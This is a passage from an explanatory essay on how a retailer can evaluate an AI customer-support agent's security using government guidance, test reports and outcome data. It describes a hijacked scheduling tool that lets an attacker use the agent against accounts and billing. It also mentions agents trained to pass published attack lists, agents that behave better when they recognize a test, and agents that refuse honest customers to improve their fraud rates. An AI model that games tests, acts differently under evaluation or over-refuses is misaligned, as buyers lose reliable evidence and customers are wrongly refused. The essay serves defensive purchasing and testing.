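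The final rules keep the emphasis on regular checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes quarterly reports and a duty to notify customers or the program of significant changes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include automated testing of changes during deployment. The rules suit a product that changes every few months, but they are for cloud services in general, so the retailer would still have to find out whether anyone attacked the agent.

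The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners assume that an agent may misbehave whatever the tests show. They think current evaluations can miss serious problems, partly because small changes in wording can change the results. They therefore advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, to give them as few permissions as possible, and to require human approval for high-impact actions.

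One of their scenarios resembles the retailer's situation. A company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and look up accounts. It connects a scheduling tool from another supplier without reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker takes over the tool. Because the agent checks its permissions only at startup, the attacker can use it to manage accounts, and then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. A test that sent hostile emails to the support agent would have missed this route.

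A strict reading of the advice would rule out even B's agent, because it handles money and personal data. A retailer that wants to use it anyway could follow the agencies' recommendation to expand permissions in stages. In the first month, the agent might only draft replies for employees to send. It could then pay refunds under $20, and later under $50, if the number of mistakes stays low. The agencies also suggest considering solutions without an agent. Ordinary software could issue a refund only when the warehouse scans a returned parcel, so an email could not trigger one early.

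| Guidance | Main idea | After the purchase | Left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Ask about the product as well as the company | Keep assessing the seller | Checking the answers and testing for prompt injection |
| FedRAMP 20x, 2026 | An assessor checks that measures exist and work | Quarterly reports, notice of significant changes | Finding out whether anyone attacked the agent |
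| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Low-risk tasks and few permissions | Monitoring, logs, red teaming | Deciding which tasks are low-risk |
| GSA's terms, described by Will, 2026 | Contractual rights to test and to stop | Notice of weaker safeguards within seven days | Designing the tests |

The retailer can borrow from all four, but it lacks the government's bargaining power. A seller that wants federal customers has to accept federal terms, but it can turn down a small retailer.

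### When a test becomes a checklist

If buyers start to demand test reports, sellers will prepare for the tests. A seller could train its agent on a published list of 500 attacks until it resists all of them, while new attacks work as well as before. Buyers would then learn as little from the test as they do from a common badge. Rahaman and colleagues warned that companies that scan online shops may already have learned the fixed test sites they must pass.

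Leaving the method open avoids a fixed list but can leave assessors unsure how much to test. In a review of its pilot, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that letting providers demonstrate security in their own way freed them from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". It also reported that assessors didn't know how deeply and broadly they had to test. Buyers can't easily compare two sellers if one assessor spent a day on the agent and another spent a month.

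The objection is weaker for tests that a seller can pass only by reducing the risk. If buyers always request a $51 refund to see whether a $50 limit works, the seller can prepare by making the limit work, which is what the buyers want. The same applies to checking whether an agent can open another customer's account. These checks can be public and stay the same for years. Lists of hostile emails are different, because an agent can learn to refuse those emails without getting better at refusing others.

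Picking questions at random helps when there are too many for the seller to prepare for individually. A seller that doesn't know which eight of its 50 controls a customer will pick needs records for all 50, and keeping real records may be easier than inventing them. But the seller still has no reason to do anything that isn't on its list of controls, so the buyer should sometimes ask about a risk the list leaves out.

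A testing firm could also keep part of its test secret. It might publish 500 attacks and hold back 500 similar ones. If an agent resists 99% of the published attacks but only 85% of the secret ones, the seller has probably trained it on the published ones, and the buyer can use the 85% figure instead.

Secret attacks don't stay secret for long, however. The agent usually runs on the seller's servers, so the seller can record every email in the test and train the agent on them afterwards. The testing firm therefore needs new attacks for each test, although programs that generate them have made this cheaper. Buyers also have to trust results they can't inspect, so a second firm should check a sample of them. And if an agent behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, new attacks won't help unless they look like ordinary email.

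Outcome data avoid some of these problems because they come from real customers and fraudsters. Retailers could tell a trade association how many improper refunds each agent grants per 10,000 emails, and the association would publish the rates. A seller can't improve its agent's rate by having the agent memorize a test. It could still improve the rate by making the agent refuse more refunds, so retailers should also report how many honest customers the agent turned away. Until enough retailers have reported, a new agent will have no record, and buyers will have to depend on tests and limits.
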